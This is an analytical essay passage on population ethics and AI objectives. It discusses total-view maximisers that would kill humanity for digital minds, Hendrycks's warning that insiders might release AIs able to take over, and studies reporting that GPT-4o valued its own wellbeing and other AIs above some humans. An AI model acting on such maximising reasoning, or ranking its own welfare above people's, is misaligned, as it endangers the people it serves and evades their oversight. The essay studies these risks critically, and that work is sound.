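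Wilkinson also distrusts our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are a good reason to take a 1% chance more seriously than people do. They are much weaker evidence about how to treat a chance of one in 10²¹, for which no one has reliable intuitions or estimates.

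*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) draws a different lesson from the devil's tickets, arguing that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history and can set it aside when it gives bad results. Tarsney takes a middle position, which a *Summary* of his work calls permissivism. It leaves some preferences incomplete, so that they are neither fanatical nor opposed to fanaticism. Either approach may suit a person, but an AI with a formal objective has no other way to decide when the formula gives bad results, so its designers would have to choose in advance where to stop using it and what to use instead.

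### Impossibility results for risky choices

The impossibility theorems can be extended to choices under uncertainty. Their conditions cover only how to rank outcomes, while a real AI chooses between prospects. But *Population Ethics under Risk* (Arrhenius and Stefánsson, 2019) shows that adding just one condition, Population State Dominance, produces the contradictions for prospects too. Under this condition, one prospect is at least as good as another if it leads to at least as good a population however the uncertainty turns out, and it is better if it also leads to a better population in some case that could happen.

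Their simplest proof begins with certain outcomes:

1. For any population with positive welfare, some larger population at a slightly lower level is at least as good. Starting from H and going down a little at a time, one reaches an enormous population at 1.
2. Raising everyone in that population to 2 makes it better, so it is now better than H.
3. By the Quality condition, H is at least as good as that population, which contradicts step 2.
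4. Now add a coin flip. If it lands heads, the same population comes about whatever the AI chooses. If it lands tails, the AI gets the outcome it chose. By Population State Dominance, the prospects have the same contradictory ranking as the outcomes.

Risk also brings back problems that theories avoid when outcomes are certain. The total view never ranks a population of miserable lives above one of happy lives. But it ranks a prospect with a 99.9% chance of 10 billion minds at −100 and a 0.1% chance of 2 × 10¹⁵ minds at 1 above H, because the prospect's expected total is about 10¹². The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it ranks a 1% chance of a population at 9,000 and a 99% chance of Z above H for certain, because the expected average is about 91. Defenders of the average view could reply that no life can go as well as 9,000, but that reply doesn't help the total view, because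 the total view's problem comes from the number of lives.

### Infinite populations

If the universe contains infinitely many happy beings, adding ten more leaves the total infinite, so an AI that compares totals has no reason to do anything. *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*, a survey of results from economics, describes the future as an endless series of generations. A good rule should rank a future higher if one generation is better off and none is worse off, and it should rank two futures equally if they differ only in the order of a finite number of generations. No rule that scores each future with a real number can do both. Fanaticism makes the problem worse. Beckstead and Thomas argue that fanatical theories rank any chance of an infinite good, however small, above every finite good. An AI with such a theory could neglect everyone alive to pursue a speculative idea in physics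 that might lead to an infinite good.

One repair, called overtaking, ranks one future above another if its running total of welfare stays ahead from some generation onwards. This leaves many futures unranked. It also depends on the order of counting, and minds scattered across infinite space have no natural order as generations do. Another repair is to discount the future. If each generation counts for 1% less than the one before, the 2,000th counts for less than two billionths of the first. The sums are then finite if there is a limit to each generation's welfare, but nothing that happens to anyone after some date can change which future ranks higher. The survey treats discounting as more reasonable than philosophers usually allow. Discounting would still be a poor rule for an AI whose decisions mostly affect people far in the future.

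### Expected value across theories

Designers who are unsure which population axiology is right could have the AI follow the one they find most likely. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) object that if the designers have only 10% credence in that axiology, the AI might choose an option they are 90% sure is much worse than another. Greaves and Ord prefer to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. The AI would then choose the option with the highest expected moral value, the credence-weighted sum from the example with H and Z above.

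Suppose the designers have 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view, and they compare the two by treating one point of average welfare as equal to one point of total welfare.

| Outcome | From the total view (1%) | From the average view (99%) | Expected moral value |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 8 × 10⁹ | 79 | 8 × 10⁹ |
| M | 2.07 × 10¹¹ | 20 | 2.07 × 10¹¹ |
| Z | 10¹³ | 1 | 10¹³ |
| S | 8.99 × 10¹² | 89 | 8.99 × 10¹² |

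Z ranks first, even though the designers are 99% sure of the average view, which ranks it last. The average view contributes too little to affect the order.

This scale is arguably unfair. A common alternative is to set the scale using a change that both theories consider an improvement. In a world of 10 billion people, giving everyone one more point of welfare raises the average by 1 and the total by 10 billion, so a point of average welfare could count for 10 billion points of total welfare. Z then scores 1.001 × 10¹³ and S scores 9.88 × 10¹², so Z narrowly wins. If the world had 12 billion people when the designers set the scale, S would win. But an AI that could make Z ten times as large would choose Z again.

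Greaves and Ord prove that this happens in general. They consider whether to add one more person, whether to reduce the risk of extinction, and whether to settle other planets. In each case, they compare how much is at stake on each theory as the population grows. On the average, variable-value and person-affecting views, the stakes against the option the total view favors stay within a fixed limit or shrink to zero. On the total view, the stakes in favor of that option either keep growing or stay constant while the opposing stakes shrink to zero. Any credence in the total view above zero therefore decides the matter on any fixed scale once the population is large enough.

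Their estimates suggest that real populations may be large enough for the total view to prevail even at a low credence. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 7 billion people per century, and the present generation can lower the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its welfare. If both theories value existing people's welfare equally, the sacrifice's net gain on the total view is 99 times its net loss on a person-affecting view. The total view therefore prevails if its credence is more than about 1% of the person-affecting view's. For settling 100,000 planets, the ratio of gain to loss is 100 million to one.

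#### The winner may be a critical-level view

Critical-level views also have stakes that grow without limit, so the total view can't overpower them. Greaves and Ord show that splitting credence among several such views has the same effect as putting all of that credence in one view, whose critical level is the credence-weighted average of theirs. The total view has a critical level of zero, so an AI with 40% credence in it and 10% in a critical level of 5, for example, acts as if it had 50% credence in a critical level of 1.

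This matters a great deal for Z, where everyone is at 1. Suppose the designers have no credence outside this family of views. If they give 97% to the total view and 3% to a critical level of 5, the effective critical level is 0.15, which is enough to put S ahead of Z. If they give 20% to the critical level of 5, Z is worth nothing. So a small credence can remove the Repugnant Conclusion as easily as it can impose it, although S still kills every human.

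Rozendal (2019) points out in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* that asymmetric views, which give suffering more weight than happiness, are also unbounded. A copy of S a thousand times larger would contain a thousand times as many victims, and the case against it would grow as fast as the case for it. An AI's conclusion about such a future would depend on its credences in the unbounded theories and on how much weight they give suffering, while its credence in the average view would hardly matter.

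#### Does this discredit the method?

Greaves and Ord accept that overpowering can show that something has gone wrong. A minuscule credence that it is wonderful to set cats on fire for fun should not decide what anyone does, and nobody should give a stranger their wallet just because he promises an astronomical reward and might conceivably be telling the truth. But Greaves and Ord think a choice about extinction is more like insuring a house, which is sensible even if the house will probably never burn down. They suggest that an honest inquirer should have a credence of at least about 1% in the total view, which is a serious theory with many defenders.

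That is a fair defence of taking extinction seriously, since most people already think extinction would be terrible. It is less convincing for Z, which requires killing everyone for the sake of a theory the designers may think is almost certainly wrong. Greaves and Ord recognise that the method leads anyone with any credence in these views to something close to the Repugnant Conclusion, and they think it more reasonable to see this as a flaw in the method. They would change the method only for extreme cases. Beckstead and Thomas show why such a change is hard to find. If an agent handles moral uncertainty with expected utility theory, any credence in a fanatical theory makes the agent fanatical.

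### Keeping one theory from deciding everything

Range normalisation can prevent overpowering by giving every theory the same amount at stake. On its scale from 0 to 1, Z scores 0 and S scores 1 under the average view, while Z scores 1 and S scores about 0.9 under the total view. Z then beats S only if the credence in the total view is above 91%.

However, the result depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose the credence in the total view is 95%, so Z ranks above S, and someone adds an outcome with 10²⁰ minds at 1. This becomes the total view's best outcome, and the total view's scores for Z and S both drop to about 0.00001. The average view's scores don't change, so S now ranks far above Z. Greaves and Ord note that including every possible outcome would avoid this dependence, but it is hard to define that set. Variance normalisation has the same difficulty, and it favours theories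 with narrow aims, as it favoured Ana.

#### Bargaining between theories

Bargaining doesn't require measuring the parties' gains on a common scale. The mathematician John Nash proposed that negotiators choose the option with the largest product of gains, where each party's gain is how much better off it is than it would be without an agreement. Multiplying one party's gains by a thousand multiplies every option's product by a thousand, so the choice stays the same.

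Suppose delegates for the total view and the existing-people view negotiate, and that without a deal the 10 billion humans will stay at 60 with no digital minds. In H, each theory gains 2 × 10¹¹, so the product of the gains is 4 × 10²². In M, the total view gains about 2 × 10¹³ and the existing-people view gains 10¹¹, for a product of about 2 × 10²⁴. The existing-people delegate would refuse Z and S because all the humans die. M has the larger product of the remaining two, so the delegates agree on it, although neither theory ranks it first. If each gain is raised to the power of its theory's credence before multiplying, M still wins as long as the credence in the total view is above about 13%.

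This compromise is attractive, but it depends on the default, meaning what happens without a deal. If the default is H, the delegate for existing people loses by moving to M and refuses. Designers would have to choose a default, and any choice favours some theories. Newberry and Ord's parliament uses the lottery that its delegates expect as the default, which is safer with moral theories than with people.

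Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, propose a different kind of parliament, made up of AIs. They worry that a powerful AI might suddenly discard values its designers were relying on if it became convinced that evolution gave people their values for reasons unrelated to moral truth. Several AIs with different outlooks would vote, and the group would act only if most or all of them agreed. An argument that persuades one member may not persuade the others, so the most likely mistake is to do nothing, which people can correct later.

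As a toy test, Dale and Saad suggest giving three copies of GPT-4 the outlooks of a utilitarian, a believer in moral rules and a defender of common sense. Experimenters would show them fabricated evidence that early death isn't bad, then ask them to vote on whether to kill a person for a slightly larger budget. The test fails if all three vote yes. Members of such a group might also collude or fall into groupthink, and the method is unsuitable for combat or driving, where doing nothing can be fatal.

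If the parliament started from H and needed unanimity, a member that cared only about existing people would block M, Z and S. This protects the humans, but makes it very hard to create even a few happy digital minds if that would make people any worse off. If the parliament started from Z, a member that followed the total view would block a return to a smaller population. Unanimity protects whatever already exists, so it is reassuring only if the starting point is acceptable.

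#### Scoring by rank

The Borda count uses only each theory's ranking of the outcomes, so assigning enormous values doesn't increase a theory's influence. Here an outcome gets 3 points from each theory that ranks it best, and tied outcomes share their points. The five theories in the table have equal weight.

| Theory | H | M | Z | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Critical level 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
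| Existing people only | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Least suffering | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of these four | 6 | 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum of all five | 8 | 8 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

With the first four theories, M wins because none of them ranks it last. Adding the average view makes S win, and the AI kills every human. This happens even if the average view gets only slightly more than three quarters of the weight given to each other theory. Two designers would therefore build AIs with opposite plans for humanity if one left the average view off the list as implausible and the other included it for balance.

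Borda scoring also ignores how much is at stake. The least-suffering view gives Z only two more points than S, whether S contains 10 billion victims or a single mind at −1. By contrast, expected value lets the size of the stakes overwhelm everything else. Bargaining comes closest to a reasonable middle here, but only because the example starts from a world where the humans are alive and doing fairly well.

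### Finding choices on which theories agree

We may be able to avoid much of this theory. Arrhenius and colleagues argue that people can often choose a good climate policy without settling population ethics, because the main theories may recommend the same policy for different reasons. One of their examples is investment in poor countries that focuses on the education and status of women and girls. This would improve lives now and reduce later climate damage. Some women would choose to have fewer children, which counts as a loss on the total view, but a safer climate could allow more good lives in the long run. If so, the policy raises both total and average wellbeing, and probably helps the worst off.

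Their argument depends on facts that may not hold for AI. They acknowledge an exception for wild animals, whose average welfare may stay within a narrow range while their numbers change, so that the total and average views give very different advice. Digital minds could be similar, because once an AI has an efficient design, each copy might live about as well as the last. The main decision would then be how many copies to make, which the total and average views disagree about.

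Theories can also agree on something terrible. Most of the earlier ones rank S above H, so an AI that acted whenever most theories agreed would kill everyone. To prevent this, designers would need to require agreement from all the theories, including those that protect existing people.

Some choices would pass this stricter test. If the AI could create the happy minds in S without the 10 billion victims, every theory in the earlier comparison would rank leaving the victims out as at least as good as including them. The same goes for raising the digital minds in M from 20 to 30 if nothing else changes. Such agreement can rule out some dreadful mistakes, but it doesn't determine how large a population the AI should aim for.

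Arrhenius and colleagues suggest another way to make the theorems less troubling. The theorems cover populations of any size, but real policies affect limited numbers, so one could follow the total view up to some enormous limit, such as 10⁵⁸ lives, and leave larger populations unranked. This avoids committing to the Repugnant Conclusion in its full form, and it may be enough for climate policy, which never involves a choice between H and Z. It makes no important difference for an AI, because Z has only 10¹⁵ minds, far below the limit, and would still rank above H.

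### Leaving the choice for later

If nobody knows which theory is right, an AI could try to preserve the ability to choose later. Of the four outcomes, H does this best, because the AI can still create digital minds later. Even M is hard to undo, because returning to H would mean ending a trillion good lives. Greaves and Ord stress that some decisions can't wait, but few decisions about filling the universe with digital minds have a deadline.

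Even on the total view, a safe delay loses only a small share of Z's value. Suppose the minds in Z would live for a billion years and waiting a century only shortens this by a century. The loss is a ten-millionth of Z's value, or 10⁸ points, which is as much as 1.25 million people in H have in total. The delay gives people a hundred years to find out whether digital minds feel anything and whether the total view is right.

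The calculation changes if waiting carries any risk. A 1% chance that a war or a rival AI destroys the opportunity would lower the expected total by 10¹³ points, more than 12 times everything in H. An AI with 10% credence in the total view would still count a loss of 10¹² points, and might act immediately instead of completing the century of reflection. Deferral therefore works only if the AI does not trade the waiting period against the size of the future. Its designers would have to make the rule against irreversible steps independent of these expected-value calculations, and decide who can lift it.

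## Testing a specification on paper and in trained models

Most people would reject a specification if it led an AI to sacrifice everyone now alive for a larger or happier population. The total view fails this test because it ranks Z, where all the humans have died, above H. Several other theories fail it by ranking S first. This became a public dispute in September 2026, when the online magazine AI Frontiers published *Suicidal Compassion* by Dan Hendrycks, who also proposed eigenism. Hendrycks argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of happy AIs.

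### Would a utilitarian replace humanity with AIs?

Hendrycks makes claims about a moral theory and about the people who build AI, and someone could accept either without the other. His argument about the theory goes like this:

1. The right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, meaning pleasure minus suffering.
2. It makes no difference which species has the wellbeing.
3. AIs may be, or become, sentient.
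4. AIs could get far more pleasure per watt than humans do, and there could be far more of them.
5. Total wellbeing is therefore greatest if AIs get all the resources, even if that leaves none for humans.

Total utilitarians can't give up the claims about total wellbeing and species, because those define their theory. The claims about AIs are factual, and the conclusion follows if they are true, but nobody yet knows whether they are. Hendrycks adds that Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to all Earth-originating intelligent life, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans specifically. The possibility that humans die out and blissful AIs inherit the universe is an hx-risk but hardly an x-risk.

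Hendrycks's claims about people are harder to establish. He writes that many influential employees of AI companies hold views inspired by utilitarianism, and he points to their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some of these ties are marriages or a shared house, which reveal little about what anyone would do with a powerful AI. He also cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals would accept the end of humanity because they expect AI to be morally better than people, and that another 5% would accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks cites no survey to support these figures.

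Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the people he names want humans to die out, but he worries about what they would do if they had to choose between human survival and an enormous amount of wellbeing. If the public voted to keep humans in control of society, a utilitarian who thinks AIs would make better decisions might be tempted to release AIs that can take over, and accept some risk of extinction. Hendrycks wants the government to block the influence of such "insider threats" once AI can do more of the research itself.

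Removing utilitarians from AI companies would not solve the problem, because an engineer with no interest in moral philosophy could still give an AI a total to maximise. The usual training tools are built for that. The companies would also lose some of the people who worry most about extinction. A commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, an online discussion of the essay, says effective altruists seem almost obsessed with preventing it.

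### Replies to the argument

Utilitarians can reply that keeping humans alive and in control is better because AIs may have no wellbeing, or more pain than pleasure. But an AI that maximises expected total welfare would need a lot of doubt to reach that conclusion. If the minds in Z might feel nothing, Z still has a higher expected total than H as long as the chance that they have welfare is above 0.08%. If their welfare might be −1 instead of 1, the chance of −1 has to reach almost exactly one half before H has the higher expected total. Doubt does give such an AI a reason to investigate before choosing, provided that waiting is safe.

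The commenter who defended effective altruists also complains that Hendrycks treats utilitarianism as false because people dislike its conclusions. Slave owners, the commenter argues, would also have disliked the conclusions of an impartial morality. The warning is fair, because humans are not neutral judges of whether to replace humans. But people who object to Z are objecting to being killed, whereas slave owners were defending their power over others. A strong judgment against killing 10 billion people is some evidence against a theory that recommends it, though not a refutation.

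Hendrycks also argues that even if utilitarianism is true, it would be deeply undemocratic to let a view that most people reject guide a technology that affects everyone. Someone could be certain of the total view and still agree that she has no right to impose it.

A utilitarian who welcomes digital successors also needs alignment to succeed, because an AI with arbitrary goals would not try to maximise anybody's wellbeing. According to one utilitarian argument, however, aligning AIs with human preferences is roughly neutral on the total view. An AI with odd goals could still be conscious and enjoy achieving them, as a person can enjoy owning a luxury watch. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, so it may arise in complex minds whether or not anyone intends it. Humans, meanwhile, seldom try to increase the number of happy beings, and they breed animals mostly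 for food. The number of conscious AIs would depend mainly on the cheapest way to produce goods, whether AIs served ordinary consumers or ran the economy for themselves.

This argument supports Hendrycks's claim about the theory, because it implies that someone who cares only about total welfare has little reason to prefer a human future. But it compares two futures in which welfare is a by-product. An AI built to maximise welfare would produce vastly more of it than either, so an AI's values matter a great deal on the total view. Anyone who cares about the people now alive also has a simple reason to want alignment, because AIs that share human preferences would try to keep those people alive.

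Torres (2026) warns in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* that replacement could also happen gradually, without anyone deciding to end humanity. Torres, who spent ten years in the movement the essay criticises, thinks utilitarians at AI companies may persuade policymakers to grant AI models moral standing, which would provide an "ethical" pretext for putting human needs second. For example, whenever a town and a data centre competed for electricity, the data centre's owners could claim that their AI models would get more welfare from each watt than the town's residents would.

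Torres is right to look for slow failures, which a test about killing everyone at once would miss. The essay is less fair about what companies believe. Torres writes that some of them insist their systems are conscious, and names Anthropic as the leader, but Askell and Carlsmith describe the company as uncertain. A claim about AI welfare isn't false just because people could misuse it. If digital minds can suffer, denying them any standing would put their needs below those of humans.

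### Giving digital minds 99.99% of the resources

Shulman and Bostrom accept that, on a simple utilitarian view, humans should hand everything to digital minds that benefit more and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful, but they don't recommend this. They compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to digital minds, and giving digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. On the total view, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. For ordinary humans, it may be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

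A very small share can be worth so much to humans because they can use only so much. The sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³. If an AI captured all of the sun's output, 0.01% would be about two billion times what people use today.

But if the AI divided only the energy people use today, the same share would be 2 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. That is a quarter of a watt per person, while a human body needs about 100 watts to stay alive. The division is therefore generous only after enormous growth. Until then, the designers would have to guarantee people a minimum amount instead of a percentage.

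Someone unsure which moral theory is right has a good reason to like the division, because it does nearly as well as possible on two views that otherwise conflict. Shulman and Bostrom add that it reflects the variety of people's moral views and could prevent a fight over the future. But it does not specify how the digital minds will live. If they live as in S, the division still leaves almost 10 billion of them in torment. Shulman and Bostrom would therefore include measures against the mass production of misery, even if these left humans somewhat worse off.

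AI Frontiers published a blunter assessment: "AIs get the cosmos and humans get to live in a terrarium." Hendrycks thinks the tiny human share shows utilitarians' priorities, and that they would choose the AIs over humans if they could not have both. That may be true of someone who sees the human share as a concession, but it is not an objection to the division itself, which people who reject utilitarianism could also support.

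#### Why a maximiser would not keep the bargain

Suppose the 10 billion humans could live at welfare level 75 on 0.01% of the resources that Z uses. In Z, that share supports digital minds with a combined welfare of 10¹¹ points, while the humans would have 7.5 × 10¹¹. The total view would then rank the division above Z. But if engineers found a design that produced 1,000 times as much welfare from the same resources, the humans' share could support digital minds with 10¹⁴ points, more than 130 times the humans' total. The division would still achieve about 99.99% of the possible total, but an AI that maximises the total would have no reason to give up the remaining 0.01%.

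The division can also fail politically. Shulman and Bostrom point out that once digital minds are an enormous majority, ordinary democratic principles would give them control of taxes and property law, and they could vote to take the human share without breaking any rule. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the division and will design later generations to want the same.

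One way to test whether limits on creating digital minds are moral is to ask whether people would accept such limits for humans. If a machine could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit how many babies each person made. They might require parents to set aside money for every child, or issue a fixed number of permits. Similar limits on digital minds need not be prejudiced. Special protection for humans can also resemble the expensive help that societies already give to elderly people, disabled people and white rhinos.

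Shulman and Bostrom are less sure whether it is acceptable to design minds to consent. Many people would object to genetically engineering children to respect their elders. But a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, and there may be no natural default. A mild preference for respecting humans also might not cause the mind any inner conflict.

Even so, engineered consent can't show that the division is fair, because the same method could produce digital minds who are happy to receive 0.01%, or nothing at all, and leave the rest to humans. A designer needs some other reason to think a division is fair before designing minds to agree to it.

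### Constraints outside the objective

A designer could instead impose side constraints, which are rules that forbid certain actions whatever the AI's objective recommends. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories of duty have this structure. In these theories, giving away your own possessions to those who would benefit more is admirable but optional, while taking someone else's for that purpose is wrong.

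A constraint works differently from a penalty inside the objective. Suppose the AI maximises total welfare minus 1,000 points for each human it kills. Killing all 10 billion subtracts 10¹³ points, which leaves Z at 9.9 × 10¹⁴, still far above H. A penalty of 100,000 points per person would bring Z down to zero, but a version of Z ten times as large would again score higher than H. A constraint removes both versions from the list before the AI adds up any scores.

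The table shows which outcome each theory ranks first before and after the designers forbid killing humans.

| Theory | All four outcomes allowed | Killing humans forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Z | M |
| Average | S | H |
| Variable value, *k* = 10¹² | S | M |
| Critical level 5 | S | M |
| Existing people only | H | H |
| Least suffering | H, M and Z tied | H and M tied |

The theories still differ on whether to create digital minds, but none of them now leads to extinction. This one rule is a large improvement, and the designers can use it without knowing which axiology is right.

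The rule is hard to write, however. Almost everything an AI does at scale slightly raises or lowers somebody's risk of death, as with the painkiller that killed one user in 100 million. A ban on any action that might kill someone would leave the AI unable to act. If the ban applied only above some probability, smaller risks could still add up, so the designers would need to limit the total risk across all the AI's decisions. They would also have to decide how much risk to accept to prevent other deaths.

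The AI's objective would also give it a reason to interpret the rule more permissively. An AI that followed the total view might never kill anyone but let hospitals run short of electricity, or encourage people to stop having children. It might decide that copying people into computers and destroying their bodies doesn't count as killing. To prevent these failures, constraints have to guarantee people certain things as well as forbid harm. For example, the AI might be required to leave humans enough land and energy to live well and raise children, and to get their free consent before copying them.

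If digital minds also have a right not to be killed, the constraint protects them as soon as they exist. Shulman and Bostrom expect that companies following current software practice would very often delete obsolete minds and replace them with newer ones. A right to life would forbid that practice and make M nearly irreversible. The designers would therefore have a strong reason to settle the rights of digital minds before creating a trillion of them.

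Human oversight, which both OpenAI and Anthropic require of their models, is a useful addition because it can catch failures nobody thought to forbid. But it depends on the overseers, who could approve Z or neglect digital minds who have no say.

### How trained models answer moral questions

These tests on paper assume that an AI has exactly the values in its specification. A trained model may have different values, so researchers also question models directly. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure utilitarian attitudes in people. Some of its nine statements measure impartial beneficence, the belief that one should help others as much as possible, even strangers and even at personal sacrifice. The others measure instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for a greater good, such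 as letting innocent people die as collateral damage to save more lives.

The models rated their agreement from 1 to 7. Because the wording and order of the options can affect a model's answer, Marraffini and colleagues used six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and repeated each question ten times, for a total of 540 answers per model. The table has the averages for some of the models and for ordinary people.

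| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |

Marraffini and colleagues discarded five of the 30 averages because the answers varied too much. Of the remaining averages, 10 of the 14 for impartial beneficence were significantly higher than the human average, and 9 of the 11 for instrumental harm were significantly lower. This pattern resembles a utilitarian objective with a constraint against harming people. But the very high beneficence scores came mostly from small models, and larger models were closer to the human average.

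The human figures come from 282 people, most of whom had been to college, although a study of more than 15,000 people in Latin America found similar averages. The questions were all in English. All 15 models are also several generations old, and newer ones may answer differently. Kirgis (2025) used another questionnaire in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* and found that models differed more from people as their capabilities increased, so we can't assume that more capable models will be more like people.

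*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) tested a later group, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on famous dilemmas. Seven of the eight models would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, and the eighth declined to choose. When the only way to save the five was to push someone off a footbridge, six refused, one again declined to choose, and only Gemini would push. Most of the models' answers therefore fit the distinction most people make between redirecting a threat and using a person as a means.

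The answers about an overcrowded lifeboat are more worrying. Seven models chose to leave behind either an artist or an elderly grandmother out of nine people, usually because the others had more useful skills or were physically stronger, while Claude chose a sailor. An AI that ranked lives by usefulness would have an obvious reason to put digital workers ahead of humans. But the question forces a choice and doesn't offer a lottery, so the answers may overstate how readily the models rank people.

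Neuman and colleagues warn that models recognise these dilemmas and may be repeating well-known discussions of them. The models' explanations may also be a performance rather than an account of how they reached their answers. Framing also matters. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models on 27 trolley problems under ten sets of instructions. It reports that the models intervened in 76% of cases when told to reason as altruists and in 80% when told to follow virtue ethics.

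### Exchange rates between lives

Asking a model for general principles can miss preferences that appear only when it makes many choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B" and saw each pair in both orders.

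Mazeika and colleagues then looked for numerical utilities that would explain the choices. They assumed that each outcome's utility varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the bell curve. For example, if *x*'s average utility is 1 higher than *y*'s and the variances add up to 1, the model picks *x* about 84% of the time.

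The fit was better for larger models, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have coherent values. They also used the utilities to work out how many lives in one group a model would trade for lives in another. For each group, they fitted a curve of the form *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of people saved. If two countries both have *a* = 1 and one country's *b* is 2.3 higher, saving one person there scores about the same as saving ten in the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

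By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. The model might deny such preferences if asked about them directly.

A critic who reran the experiment argued that these figures don't measure the value of lives. The model had to choose which state of the world it would prefer, given an observation about each. News that doctors saved an American from malaria also implies that malaria has reached someone in America, which is bad. You could therefore prefer to hear about a Nigerian patient without valuing Nigerians more. When the critic specified that only one group could be saved, the gaps between countries became much smaller.

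One of the researchers replied that the prompts concerned terminal illness, which exists everywhere, and that a version specifying that the patients "would otherwise die" made the choice clear. The critic answered that the published code seemed to draw the chart from a version without those words. This exchange leaves the ten-to-one ratio in serious doubt, but it doesn't show that the models value everyone equally. Developers would be wise to keep testing for such biases with clearer questions.

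The shape of the curve also matters for large populations. On a logarithmic curve, going from one life saved to ten adds as much value as going from a billion to ten billion. An AI that maximised expected value on this curve would be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and a coin flip between saving one and saving 100, although the coin flip saves about 50 on average. This is the opposite of fanaticism, but nobody has shown that the curve still fits when the numbers reach trillions.

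#### Do the preferences hold together?

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a harder test, which requires a model that prefers A to B to also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika's list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They asked models to choose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, repeating each question 20 times. A model passed a comparison only if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

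| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest was less consistent than the middle one. The test is strict, since one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure, but the result still casts doubt on the idea that coherent values appear automatically as models grow. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) adds to this doubt with its main finding that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one.

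If a model has no single ranking, no one can predict from its answers what it would do with the whole future, because it might choose H or Z depending on how it is asked.

Developers could try to change a model's preferences directly. Mazeika and colleagues trained one to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on US census data. This reduced political bias, including in situations the training did not cover. But someone still had to decide who sat in the assembly, and an assembly of Americans leaves out most humans and all digital minds.

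### From answers to behaviour

Questionnaires are useful for finding warning signs. If a model consistently answers that it would kill people to bring about a larger population, its developers should respond without waiting to see whether it would act on those answers. Developers can also use the same questions before and after a round of training to see how the answers change.

Reassuring answers are much weaker evidence. If a model gives no harmful answers in 540 trials, and the trials are independent, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.55% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, about 5,500 of every million decisions would be harmful. For some decisions, such as whether to bring about Z, a single error is enough to do the harm.

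A model's answers may also fail to predict its actions. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. The critic objected that such questions are hypothetical and that models can probably tell. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a gap between models' fitted utilities and their behaviour, even though those utilities correctly predicted at least 85% of the choices held back from the fitting.

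Models may also judge differently in groups. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models rated how acceptable decisions in moral dilemmas were, either alone or after a group discussion, and their judgments were more utilitarian in groups. This is a problem for Dale and Saad's proposal to have several AIs vote as a safeguard. If discussion makes every member more willing to sacrifice someone, requiring a unanimous vote offers less protection than it seems to.

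None of these experiments tests whether models would choose to create more beings. The Greatest Good Benchmark and the trolley problems concern people who already exist, and Ajayi and colleagues left out outcomes that they could improve only by increasing a quantity. Researchers could test this by giving models the comparisons between civilisations that Caviola and colleagues gave to people, and the four pairs from the proof about H, A, B and C. A model with a complete ranking must violate at least one of that theorem's conditions, and its answers to the four pairs would show which.

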